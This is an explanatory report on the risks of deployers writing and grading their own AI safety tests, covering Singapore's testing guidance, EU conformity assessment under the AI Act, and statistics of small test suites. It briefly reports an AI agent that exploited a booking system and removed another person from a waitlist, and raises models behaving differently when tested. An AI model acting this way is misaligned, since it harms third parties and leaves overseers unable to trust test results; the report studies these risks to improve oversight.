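# Risks of letting deployers define and run their own AI safety tests

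## Who writes the safety tests for an AI product

A business that uses an AI model in its own product or work is called a deployer. Deployers often build their products on a model that another company, the model developer, trained. For example, a bank, an airline or a pharmacy chain might rent access to a large language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to what people type) and add instructions, documents and software to make a help desk or booking assistant. Before customers use the finished product, someone has to check that it does not give dangerous advice or leak private data. Often the deployer's own staff write the tests, run them, grade the answers and decide what counts as a pass.

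A set of tests that a deployer writes for its own product is called a custom evaluation. Each test case consists of one input to the product and a rule for judging the response, and the test cases together form the test suite. A grader, which can be a person, a program or a second AI model, applies the rules. The pass mark is the score at which the deployer judges the product fit for release. A false pass occurs when a product passes its suite but is unacceptable.

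### Model tests and product tests

Model developers also test their models, often extensively. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method, and employ people to try to make the model misbehave. But a deployer's customers never use the model by itself. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists four parts that typically surround it. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions. A knowledge base holds documents, and software searches them for passages relevant to the user's question and adds those passages to the model's input. An input filter screens what the user types, and an output filter screens the model's reply.

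Many deployers receive their model as a managed service, so they can't change the model itself, only the prompts and filters around it. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) starts from this situation. Simple changes to the prompts and filters, such as a reworded refusal or a different filter setting, can significantly alter how easily users can misuse the product.

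For *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests and changed only the system prompt, using eight kinds of instruction, such as "answer directly", "refuse" and "ask for clarification". A model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at telling them from safe ones, or just more likely to refuse any request. To separate these effects, the paper uses two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then discriminability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the refusal criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

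The choice of prompt had little effect on d′, which measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. It averaged 2.46 under prompts to answer and 2.25 under prompts to rely on evidence. The prompt had more effect on c, which measures how reluctant a model is to refuse. It fell from 0.553 under prompts to answer to 0.302 under prompts to refuse, and it moved in the same direction in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that shift raises the share of unsafe requests refused from about 74% to 82%, and the share of safe requests wrongly refused from about 4% to 7%. The three frontier models received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result rests mainly on the open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which received 850. If this holds more widely, the developer's tests are informative about how well a product can tell harmful requests from harmless ones,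 because that depends largely on the model. They are less informative about how readily the product refuses, because that depends partly on a prompt that the deployer wrote and the developer never saw.

The documents a product reads also affect its safety. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found across eight open models that adding a relevant web page to a harmful request made compliance more likely, even when the page was genuine and warned against the behaviour. Tools let a product act, which can lead to failures that a question-and-answer benchmark can't capture. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, that was asked to book a gym class in Australia. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waitlist.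 IMDA's newer kit for agents, which Chee also describes, therefore covers the tools an agent uses, the data it reads and whether it keeps within its permissions.

### How Singapore tests

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested two of the government's own chatbots before releasing them to the public. The team began with its own list of hazards, in three groups: undesirable content such as hate speech; specialised advice on law, money or medicine, because citizens may act on what a government chatbot tells them; and political content, because the civil service has to stay neutral. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts, then made 33,600 harder ones by placing the basic prompts inside known attack templates. They looked only at each chatbot's inputs and outputs, as a user would. An AI grader judged whether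 the chatbot had refused, and the safety score was the share of safe responses.

Little of that list would suit another organisation. Goh and colleagues give the example of a maker of aerospace parts, which can ignore hateful content but not technical errors, whereas hateful content matters more for a companion chatbot. They also state that tests of this sort complement the model developer's tests rather than replace them.

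IMDA's Starter Kit extends the approach to businesses in general and lists five risks. To illustrate them, suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a rented model, draws on medicine leaflets and can look up the status of a customer's prescription. The chain's product team writes 60 test cases, has a second AI model grade the responses and sets the pass mark at 95%, so the chatbot can be released if it passes 57 of them.

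| Risk | Meaning | A failure at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Wrong or invented statements | The chatbot gives a dose that appears in no leaflet |
| Bias in decision making | Systematically unfair treatment of some groups | It refers older customers to a pharmacist less often than younger ones with the same symptoms |
| Undesirable content | Harmful or illegal content, or content that breaks company policy | It helps a suicidal customer work out an overdose |
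| Data leakage | Disclosure of sensitive information | It shows one customer another's prescription |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Giving way to inputs that try to override the safeguards | A user poses as a doctor and gets round its instructions |

### The decisions inside a test suite

The pharmacy's 95% looks like a measurement. It is also the product of half a dozen decisions, all of which the chain made itself.

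A deployer that writes its own tests has to choose which hazards to include. IMDA advises deployers to list the product's common uses, ask which of the five risks apply to each, and then ask whether those risks are material. According to IMDA, organisations generally count a risk as material if a bad output would have reputational or legal consequences, though they also commonly consider effects on safety and life opportunities. That definition can miss harms to customers that are unlikely to affect the company. The pharmacy's team may also reason that its chatbot is there for shop questions, and so write no test case about self-harm. IMDA recommends no ready-made benchmark for bias or data leakage because both depend heavily on the product, so a public question set won't supply the cases a deployer fails to think of in those areas.

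For the test inputs, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Sixty cases spread evenly over five risks give only twelve per risk. Wording matters as much as number. Product staff type complete sentences and spell the drug's name correctly, while customers misspell it, use a brand name from another country or mention their other medicine only in the fourth message. GovTech's team included Singlish, the local colloquial English, in its prompts for this reason. It is easier to write test cases by trying things on the chatbot and keeping the exchanges that went well, but this selects cases the chatbot already handles.

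Every grader makes errors. Fixed rules, such as a search for the words "I cannot", are cheap to run and consistent but miss paraphrases. AI graders can assess free text, but IMDA cautions that they can give different verdicts on different runs, favour longer answers and share the weaknesses being tested. If the pharmacy's grader cannot detect that ibuprofen is risky for someone taking warfarin, it will pass a chatbot that misses the same risk. Goh and colleagues tell organisations to "evaluate the evaluator" against human judgements. The grader's instructions can also be too lenient. For example, a rule that passes any response mentioning a pharmacist will pass "take two, and ask your pharmacist if you feel unwell".

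The Singapore guidance gives reasoning about the pass mark but few numbers. Goh and colleagues decline to give a general figure, and IMDA leaves it to each organisation. The pharmacy's 95% matches the default in Litmus, the testing service that GovTech built for government agencies. The reasoning behind Litmus is that most users are benign and no product withstands every clever attack. That reasoning applies poorly to a customer who asks an ordinary question about a child's dose. Even under Litmus, somebody must investigate a single failure in high-stakes cases such as harmful specialised advice, whatever the overall score. IMDA calls such limits "hard gates" and sets the tolerance at zero for known cases of illegal content and for topics like self-harm. Without a hard gate, the pharmacy would score the same 95% whether its three wrong answers were about opening hours or children's doses.

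IMDA wants the pass mark fixed before testing, to prevent "moving goalposts", but allows changes afterwards if the deployer has evidence for them and documents them. It also lets the deployer set the pass mark by comparison with human staff, a competitor's product, the bare model or the previous version, so a team that wants a low pass mark can choose a weak comparison.

The deployer also decides how often to run the suite. The same model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so IMDA recommends repeating tests and looking at the worst score as well as the average. Nothing stops a team from running the suite until it passes and filing that run. After release, IMDA advises retesting on a schedule, when user feedback reveals a gap, and after any significant change to the model, the system prompt or the connected systems. The model developer makes some of those changes,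 and a pharmacy that does not watch for them may keep relying on results from an earlier version of its chatbot.

Last, the deployer decides what to publish. IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, also voluntary, propose an information card for users with at least one substantive disclosure in each of four areas, including reliability and safety. A warning that the chatbot can make factual errors and that users should verify important answers would qualify, but "We take safety seriously" would not. The pharmacy could therefore meet the minimum without revealing its score, its pass mark or any test cases. Withholding some details is reasonable, since attackers could use a published list of attack prompts. GovTech's account gives the size of its test sets but no scores for the two chatbots.

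### First, second and third parties

People who assess ordinary products classify a test by the tester's relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that supplies the product tests it, as the pharmacy does with its chatbot. In a second-party assessment, the tester has an interest in the product as a buyer or user, such as a hospital group that tries out the chatbot before licensing it for its own patients. A third-party assessor is independent of both sides. Each label applies to a particular product. The model developer's tests are first-party tests of the model inside the chatbot, but they are not first-, second- or third-party tests of the chatbot itself. Product law adds formal procedures for declaring and certifying the outcome.

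Singapore is trying to build up third-party testing. By May 2025, IMDA and its subsidiary AI Verify Foundation had paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, and in October 2026 IMDA announced the first five firms to win accreditation. *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* gives the motive, which is that claiming a system is safe differs from having someone else attest to it. Under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, an assessment covers only an agreed scope at one point in time. It leaves out later changes and the risks of connecting the product to other systems, and the business keeps the remaining risk. If the deployer helps set the scope, an outside tester can miss the same risks the deployer overlooked.

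### Missing something and gaming the test

Crushing a slow-release tablet can release the whole dose at once, but the pharmacy's suite might have no case about it. Perhaps nobody on the team thought of it, or perhaps somebody tried the question, saw a bad answer and left it out. The suite and the danger to the customer are the same either way. The first would be an honest omission, but the second would be gaming, which here means making a choice about the test because of how it affects the result.

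CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the common practice of training models to do well on particular benchmarks as teaching to the test. It also raises the possibility that developers might encourage a model to behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. A deployer can game its own tests in a milder way, without training anything, by adding a sentence to the system prompt for every test case that fails. Some of these changes are legitimate fixes, since one reason to test is to find problems to fix. But once the team has tuned the chatbot to its test questions, the score on them is weak evidence of how it will handle other questions.

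Much of what happens in practice probably falls between impartial testing and deliberate manipulation. For example, a team rereads a failed test case, finds the wording ambiguous and deletes it. The deletion may be defensible, but if the team rereads only failed cases, each deletion raises the score, even if everyone involved believes they are being honest. A fair check is whether the team would have deleted the case if it had passed.

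Overlooking a question and discarding an awkward one need different remedies. Pharmacists, customer complaints and outside testers can all supply questions that a product team missed, but they do little about a team that discards questions. To address that, a deployer needs to record when it set the pass mark, which cases it removed and why, and every run, including the failures.

### The case for deployers testing their own products

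There are good reasons for deployers to write the safety tests. IMDA's guidelines on transparency are based on the view that deployers know their applications and users best, and an example from Goh and colleagues supports this. The owner of a refund chatbot may want it to decline any conversation about self-harm, but a general-purpose safety classifier would pass a kind and sensible reply because it has no information about the owner's policy. Deployers can also test early and often. GovTech's tests found problems while the developers could still fix them, and an in-house suite can run after each change to the prompt, whereas an outside assessment covers only the version that was assessed. Outside testers are also scarce, and AI Verify Foundation describes the supply of such services as nascent. Finally, deployers answer to users when something goes wrong, so they have their own reason to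 find the worst failures first.

Local knowledge is the strongest of these arguments. It is a reason for the pharmacy to write test cases, but much less of a reason for the same team to grade them, set the pass mark and decide afterwards which failures count. Outsiders can sometimes acquire this knowledge too. IMDA reports that the British testing firm Advai examined CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. After using public benchmarks for a quick first view, the testers wrote 386 prompts of their own, with doctored content and scam-style wording. IMDA judged such tailored tests essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service.

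## How self-declaration and third-party certification work in product law and the EU AI Act

Makers of lamps, toys and internet routers have tested their own products for decades, and European Union law sets out how they must do it. Before selling a product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets its legal requirements. For many products, the assessment ends in a self-declaration, the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies. Riskier products often need third-party certification. A certifier designated by an EU state for this purpose is called a notified body. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses both routes and relies mainly on self-declaration.

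### Self-declaration step by step

The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) is a template for product laws. It describes eight basic assessment procedures, modules A to H, and lawmakers choose among them for each type of product. Module A, or internal production control, is the lightest. A company that makes desk lamps would follow it roughly like this:

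1. It analyses the lamp's risks, such as electric shock and fire, and identifies the essential requirements, meaning the results that the law requires the product to achieve.
2. It chooses technical solutions that meet those requirements, usually from a harmonised standard, a technical standard written to support a particular EU law.
3. It tests the lamp or pays a laboratory to do so.
4. It compiles a technical file containing the risk analysis, the design drawings, a list of the standards it applied, its calculations and the test reports.
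5. It controls production so that every lamp matches the file.
6. It declares on its sole responsibility that the lamp complies, and puts the CE mark on each one. It keeps the declaration and the file for ten years in case an authority wants them.

Three European organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, develop harmonised standards. A product that follows one has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the rules the standard covers. According to the EU's *Conformity assessment*, an official guide for businesses, the standards are voluntary. The lamp company could use its own technical specification instead, but it would then have to explain in more detail in its file how the lamp meets the law.

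Nobody outside the company has to see the lamp or the file before the lamp goes on sale. Public authorities inspect products already on the market, a process called market surveillance. They can order a company to withdraw or recall an unsafe lamp, and they can also act against a lamp that meets every rule but is still dangerous. An incomplete file is itself a breach. When authorities report a non-compliant product, they must indicate whether the product failed the requirements or the harmonised standard had shortcomings. If the standard was at fault, the Commission raises the problem with the organisation that wrote it, which can lead to a better test for every manufacturer.

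### What a notified body adds

According to a European Commission explainer, self-assessment may be enough for some products, such as those of low risk and complexity. For riskier products, lawmakers can choose Module B, in which a notified body examines the design. The manufacturer applies to one body of its choice and declares that it has not applied to another. The body reads the technical file and, in two of the module's three variants, also examines specimens. It checks that the manufacturer correctly applied any harmonised standards it followed, and that any solutions it devised itself meet the essential requirements. The body then issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons, and it informs the other notified bodies of any refusal. Later changes that might affect compliance need further approval.

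The manufacturer therefore no longer makes the final decision on whether its risk analysis and the solution it devised were adequate. But the manufacturer chooses the notified body and hires it under contract. The notified body may release its report only with the manufacturer's agreement, except to fulfil its duties to the authorities that supervise it.

Some procedures lie between these two. Module A1 adds tests on every individual product, and Module A2 adds checks at random intervals. In both, the manufacturer can use an accredited in-house body instead of a notified body. According to the Commission's explainer, the in-house body may only do conformity assessment and must be independent of the people who design, make and sell the product. Few product teams that write custom evaluations would qualify, because they usually build the product too.

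Each product law determines which products need a notified body. British rules that implement EU limits on hazardous substances in electrical equipment, set out in *Prohibitions and Obligations on Economic Operators* (2019), require only Module A (self-declaration). Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, the requirement depends on the product's category. CRA Guide's *Product categories* explains that makers of ordinary products can use Module A. Makers of "important" products in class I can use it only if they have applied harmonised standards, which somebody else wrote, and they need an outside assessor where no such standard exists. Makers of class II products generally need a notified body. Open-source products with public documentation are exempt from these restrictions in both classes.

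### Which AI systems need an outside assessor

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires a conformity assessment only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must already undergo third-party assessment under other EU law. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates credit.

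The provider must carry out the assessment. This is roughly the business that develops a system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. The routes below follow the European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the Act's article on assessment, and the changes that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made to the Act.

| Kind of AI system | Who assesses it | If harmonised standards are missing |
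|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice | A notified body must assess it, unless the provider can apply the Commission's own specifications |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as sorting CVs | The provider | The provider still assesses it |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires | The manufacturer loses any right to self-assess that depends on standards, unless the Commission's own specifications fill the gap in the AI rules |
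| AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the law for that sector requires | Depends on that law |
| A use in Annex III that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Nobody | No effect |
| Everything else, such as most shop chatbots | Nobody | No effect |

A provider of CV-sorting software follows Annex VI, the Act's version of Module A. It checks that its quality management system, the written procedures for controlling design, testing and data, meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the software complies. It then confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after release match the documentation, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark.

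When a biometric system goes to a notified body, Annex VII requires that body to review the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It also continues to audit the provider afterwards. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Annex VI has no equivalent of these later audits, so the provider of a CV sorter assesses its quality management system only once. A substantial modification does require a new assessment.

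Jacobs and colleagues also found a gap in the Act. An AI component is high-risk only if product law requires third-party assessment, so an exemption from that assessment also removes the Act's high-risk requirements. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt, even in device classes that medical device law treats as higher-risk.

### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

Article 6 allows a provider to conclude that its own system is not high-risk, even if the system's use is listed in Annex III. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, and its role must be limited, for example to a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has finished, or preparing for an assessment that someone else will make. Software that files job applications by date would probably qualify, but scoring the applicants would rule it out because systems that profile people always count as high-risk.

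The provider must document this judgement before release and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can request the document. Regulation 2026/1744 kept these duties but shortened the database entry. This resembles self-declaration, except that the provider is declaring the rules for high-risk systems do not apply. A mistake here matters more than a badly written test case because it removes the duty to do the assessment at all.

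### When a business customer becomes a provider

The word "deployer" has a narrower meaning in EU law than in ordinary discussion of AI products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a deployer as a body that uses an AI system under its authority. A pharmacy chain that buys a finished chatbot and uses it is a deployer. If the chain builds the chatbot on a rented model and releases it under its own name, as in the earlier example, it is probably the chatbot's provider, while the model developer remains the provider of the model.

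That would give the chain few duties unless the chatbot is high-risk. It probably isn't, as long as the chain offers it as a source of product information. If the chain intended it to guide treatment, the chatbot could count as a medical device, which might well need assessment by a notified body. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The chain's own description of its chatbot therefore helps determine whether the strict rules apply.

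Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system in three cases: if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has changed its purpose and must carry out the full assessment. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing what information and access the provider needs.

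Substantial modification is harder to recognise. It means a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments, a new system prompt alone changed how readily a model refused requests. The customer is the first to judge whether rewriting a prompt has made it a provider, and the answer depends on what the original provider planned for and how much the model's behaviour changes.

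A business that remains a deployer has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. Article 27 also requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes who the system might harm, how, and what the deployer will do about it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. Neither article requires the deployer to write a test suite.

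### Dates and missing standards

None of the high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. A system released before its date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A CV sorter launched in November 2027 might never need an assessment if its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law.

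The main official reason for the delay was that providers did not have the standards they needed. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission pressed for delivery at a meeting of the responsible committee the following month, when the drafts were at varying stages. The regulation of July 2026 still cited late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

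According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard published by CEN and CENELEC creates the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act and a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal. A standard finished in December 2026 could therefore leave providers less than a year to work with it before the first deadline, depending on how long the review takes.

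### Who writes the requirement

EU law limits lead in electrical equipment to 0.1% of the weight of each material. A lamp manufacturer tests its own solder and signs its own declaration, so it can measure badly or lie about the result, but it cannot raise the limit to 0.3%. An inspector can buy the lamp, repeat the measurement and compare the result with the same limit. For many other hazards, the law states a general requirement, and a harmonised standard supplies the test method and the limit.

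The pharmacy, by contrast, chose its own hazards, test cases and pass mark, so it could get a passing result by choosing easier tests, without falsifying anything. An inspector who repeated the tests would learn only whether the chatbot passes them. To find out whether the chatbot is safe, the inspector would first have to decide what "safe" means for a pharmacy chatbot.

The difference is one of degree. Manufacturers may use their own specifications, and their employees often sit on the committees that write the standards. Other groups can also take part. For example, the European Trade Union Confederation attended the AI committee's November meeting. Product law also has a safeguard. Under a recital in the European Union's 2008 decision, lawmakers should word essential requirements precisely enough that people can assess conformity even without a harmonised standard.

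Parts of the AI Act meet that test. It is fairly easy to check whether a system keeps logs or comes with instructions. The Act's performance requirements are much less definite. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy and an acceptable level of remaining risk, and providers must test against predefined measures and thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Without a standard, the provider chooses those measures and thresholds.

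Suppose a CV sorter shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women with similar qualifications. The software passes if the provider's rule allows a gap of up to ten percentage points, but fails if the rule requires the women's rate to be at least 90% of the men's, because 24 is only 80% of 30. Both rules are defensible, and the provider could choose either before running the test. It could also decide not to compare older and younger applicants. Like the pharmacy, this provider largely decides for itself what counts as good enough.

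Unlike the pharmacy, the provider has to set its thresholds in advance, keep the test reports in a file for the authorities and sign for the result. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an unofficial copy of the amended law, lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of these duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. An authority could reject a threshold as inappropriate, but it would have to argue each case separately.

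New standards may narrow this gap without closing it. One of the drafts covers quality management. Such a standard typically describes how a company should organise its testing, including who approves a pass mark and where the company records it, which would make it harder to change the pass mark unnoticed. The standard might not set the pass mark itself, because the tolerable error rate for sorting CVs differs from the one for scoring exams.

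### Light procedures or strict ones

The EU generally favours light procedures. Jacobs and colleagues quote the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), which advises lawmakers to choose the least onerous modules given the product and its hazards. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and bought the EU time when it should have reduced the burden. Self-declaration also makes trade easier and spares small companies the cost and wait of certification.

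Another practical argument for self-declaration is that few certifiers have experience with AI. The Omnibus gives existing product certifiers until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, so if every CV sorter and credit-scoring system needed a notified body now, many providers would probably have to wait. Without harmonised standards, notified bodies, like providers, would also have no external limit to apply and would have to judge for themselves what is appropriate. Outside certifiers have made serious mistakes even with established standards.

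Jacobs and colleagues argue for more oversight because a single inspection of an AI system is inconclusive. Some systems change as they learn in use, and others are too opaque for anyone to predict their behaviour reliably. They therefore want assessors to examine both the system and the organisation behind it, and to keep checking once customers are using the system. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which has an interest in certification because it approves certifiers. The Omnibus moved the rules for AI in products in the direction they wanted. The original Act let some certifiers assess the AI system without assessing the provider's quality management, and the Commission's first proposal risked letting them assess quality management without assessing the system. The final text requires both assessments and continuing surveillance, but it does not extend these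 requirements to stand-alone systems such as CV sorters.

The Commission's rationale for self-assessment, that a product is simple and low-risk, also fits Annex III poorly. It may apply to a desk lamp, but Annex III lists high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs. Market surveillance also can't compensate as easily. A customer who gets a shock from a lamp knows something is wrong, but a rejected applicant rarely learns how the software ranked other people, so authorities are likely to receive fewer complaints.

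The shortage of certifiers is a good reason not to require one for every Annex III system at once, but a weaker reason for letting providers assess themselves on the same terms whether or not a standard exists. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule for class I products and the AI Act's own rule for biometrics both require third-party assessment when there is no outside standard to follow. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to other Annex III systems without a new law, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

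## What statistics and economics predict about self-written tests

A small test suite limits what a deployer that tests honestly can learn, and a deployer that wants a pass has several easy ways to get one. Fairly simple mathematics shows how large these effects can be. The pharmacy chatbot from the earlier example is tested on 60 cases and passes if it gets at least 57 right. The chatbot is imaginary, so the failure rates below are assumptions.

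### What 60 correct answers can prove

Suppose the chatbot gets all 60 right, and let p be the share of real conversations in which it would fail. If the cases are independent random draws from what customers ask, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 4.9%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above 4.9%. If customers hold 100,000 conversations a year, about 4,900 of them could go wrong even after a perfect test.

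Surgeons face the same problem when they report operations without complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, its highest plausible risk is about 3/n.

| Test cases, all passed | Highest failure rate compatible with the result | Failures in 100,000 conversations |
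|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 22,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4,900 |
| 299 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 |

If the pharmacy divides its cases evenly among IMDA's five risks, the top row applies to each one. Twelve tests could find no data leakage even if leaks happened in more than a fifth of the conversations where one could occur. If the system barely passes, with 57 right out of 60, its true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

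The common formula for error bars hides this uncertainty because it gives a perfect score a margin of error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such formulas usually make error bars far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases.

The 4.9% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions, and that analysts should include what they already know in their estimates. If the chain has a year of clean records from a similar chatbot, it can reasonably be more confident than the table alone would justify, but a new product has no such record.

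The calculation also assumes that each case adds new information, but teams often write a dozen questions and then produce variants of each. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of this on a mathematics benchmark. Scores on 100 problems typically varied between draws by 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from 10.

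The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per question and ρ measures how similarly the variants behave. Qiu found a ρ of 0.74 for the mathematics templates. If the pharmacy's suite had 12 questions in five versions each, with the same ρ, its 60 cases would count as about 15 independent ones, and a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate as high as roughly 18%. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike. Their ρ was about 0.04, at which the 60 cases would count as 52.

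Testing variants of a query can still be useful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a harmful query changed the estimated chance of a harmful response, so a pass on one wording is weak evidence about the others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the problem of small samples. It estimates how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to about a thousand times as many queries. The method needs a probability for each query, which a single pass or fail doesn't provide.

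### Hazards with no test cases

The 4.9% limit applies only to questions like those in the suite. To see what happens to the rest, divide the chatbot's use into categories. If category k makes up a share wₖ of conversations and the chatbot fails in a share fₖ of them, the overall failure rate is

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses this kind of sum for systems of several AI agents, with the shares taken from usage logs or declared by the team. Suppose the pharmacy's suite matches customers' questions, except that nobody thought to include crushing or mixing medicines, and the shares and failure rates are as follows.

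| Kind of question | Conversations in 100,000 | Test cases | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and stock | 70,000 | 43 | 1% | 700 |
| Prescription status | 20,000 | 12 | 2% | 400 |
| Ordinary doses | 8,000 | 5 | 3% | 240 |
| Crushing or mixing medicines | 2,000 | 0 | 40% | 800 |
| All | 100,000 | 60 | 2.1% | 2,140 |

This chatbot would pass about 99% of the time, averaging fewer than one wrong answer in 60. Yet more than a third of its failures, and probably the most dangerous ones, fall in the category without test cases. Adding 1,000 questions about opening hours would measure its accuracy on opening hours more precisely but provide no information about crushed tablets. The test results would be the same even if all 2,000 of those conversations ended badly.

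A test's score depends on its mix of questions, even when it covers every category. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked 90% easier questions and 10% harder ones would get about 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%. A deployer that chooses the mix can therefore change its score substantially without changing the product.

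Zhao also separates testing to find faults, which should concentrate on difficult and suspicious inputs, from testing to estimate how often a product will fail, which needs inputs that resemble ordinary use. GovTech's test with 33,600 attack prompts was the first kind. The number of faults a team has fixed is also a poor guide to how often the product will fail. In a study of IBM software that Zhao cites, about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

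One suite can serve both purposes if the team reweights the results. The pharmacy could devote 30 of its cases to crushing and mixing medicines, but count that category as 2% of the total when it estimates the overall rate. It would still want a separate limit for serious errors. Zhao's example of such a limit, for a billing-dispute chatbot, requires 95% confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Meeting that limit would take at least 119 independent test conversations without a serious failure, about twice the size of the pharmacy's whole suite.

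### Running the test until it passes

Suppose instead that the chatbot has a 9% chance of failing any question. It will average 91% on a 60-question suite, but in 20% of runs it will, by luck, get the 57 correct answers needed to pass. If the team runs the test ten times and keeps the best result, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one pass. The best of the ten scores will average about 96%, even though the chatbot has not improved.

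This assumes that the runs are independent. If the chatbot always got the same questions wrong, repeating the suite would change nothing. Real models fall between these two extremes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict from a single run of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, differed from the majority verdict over 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts. At that rate, one run of the pharmacy's suite would wrongly pass or fail four or five cases, when the pass mark allows only three failures.

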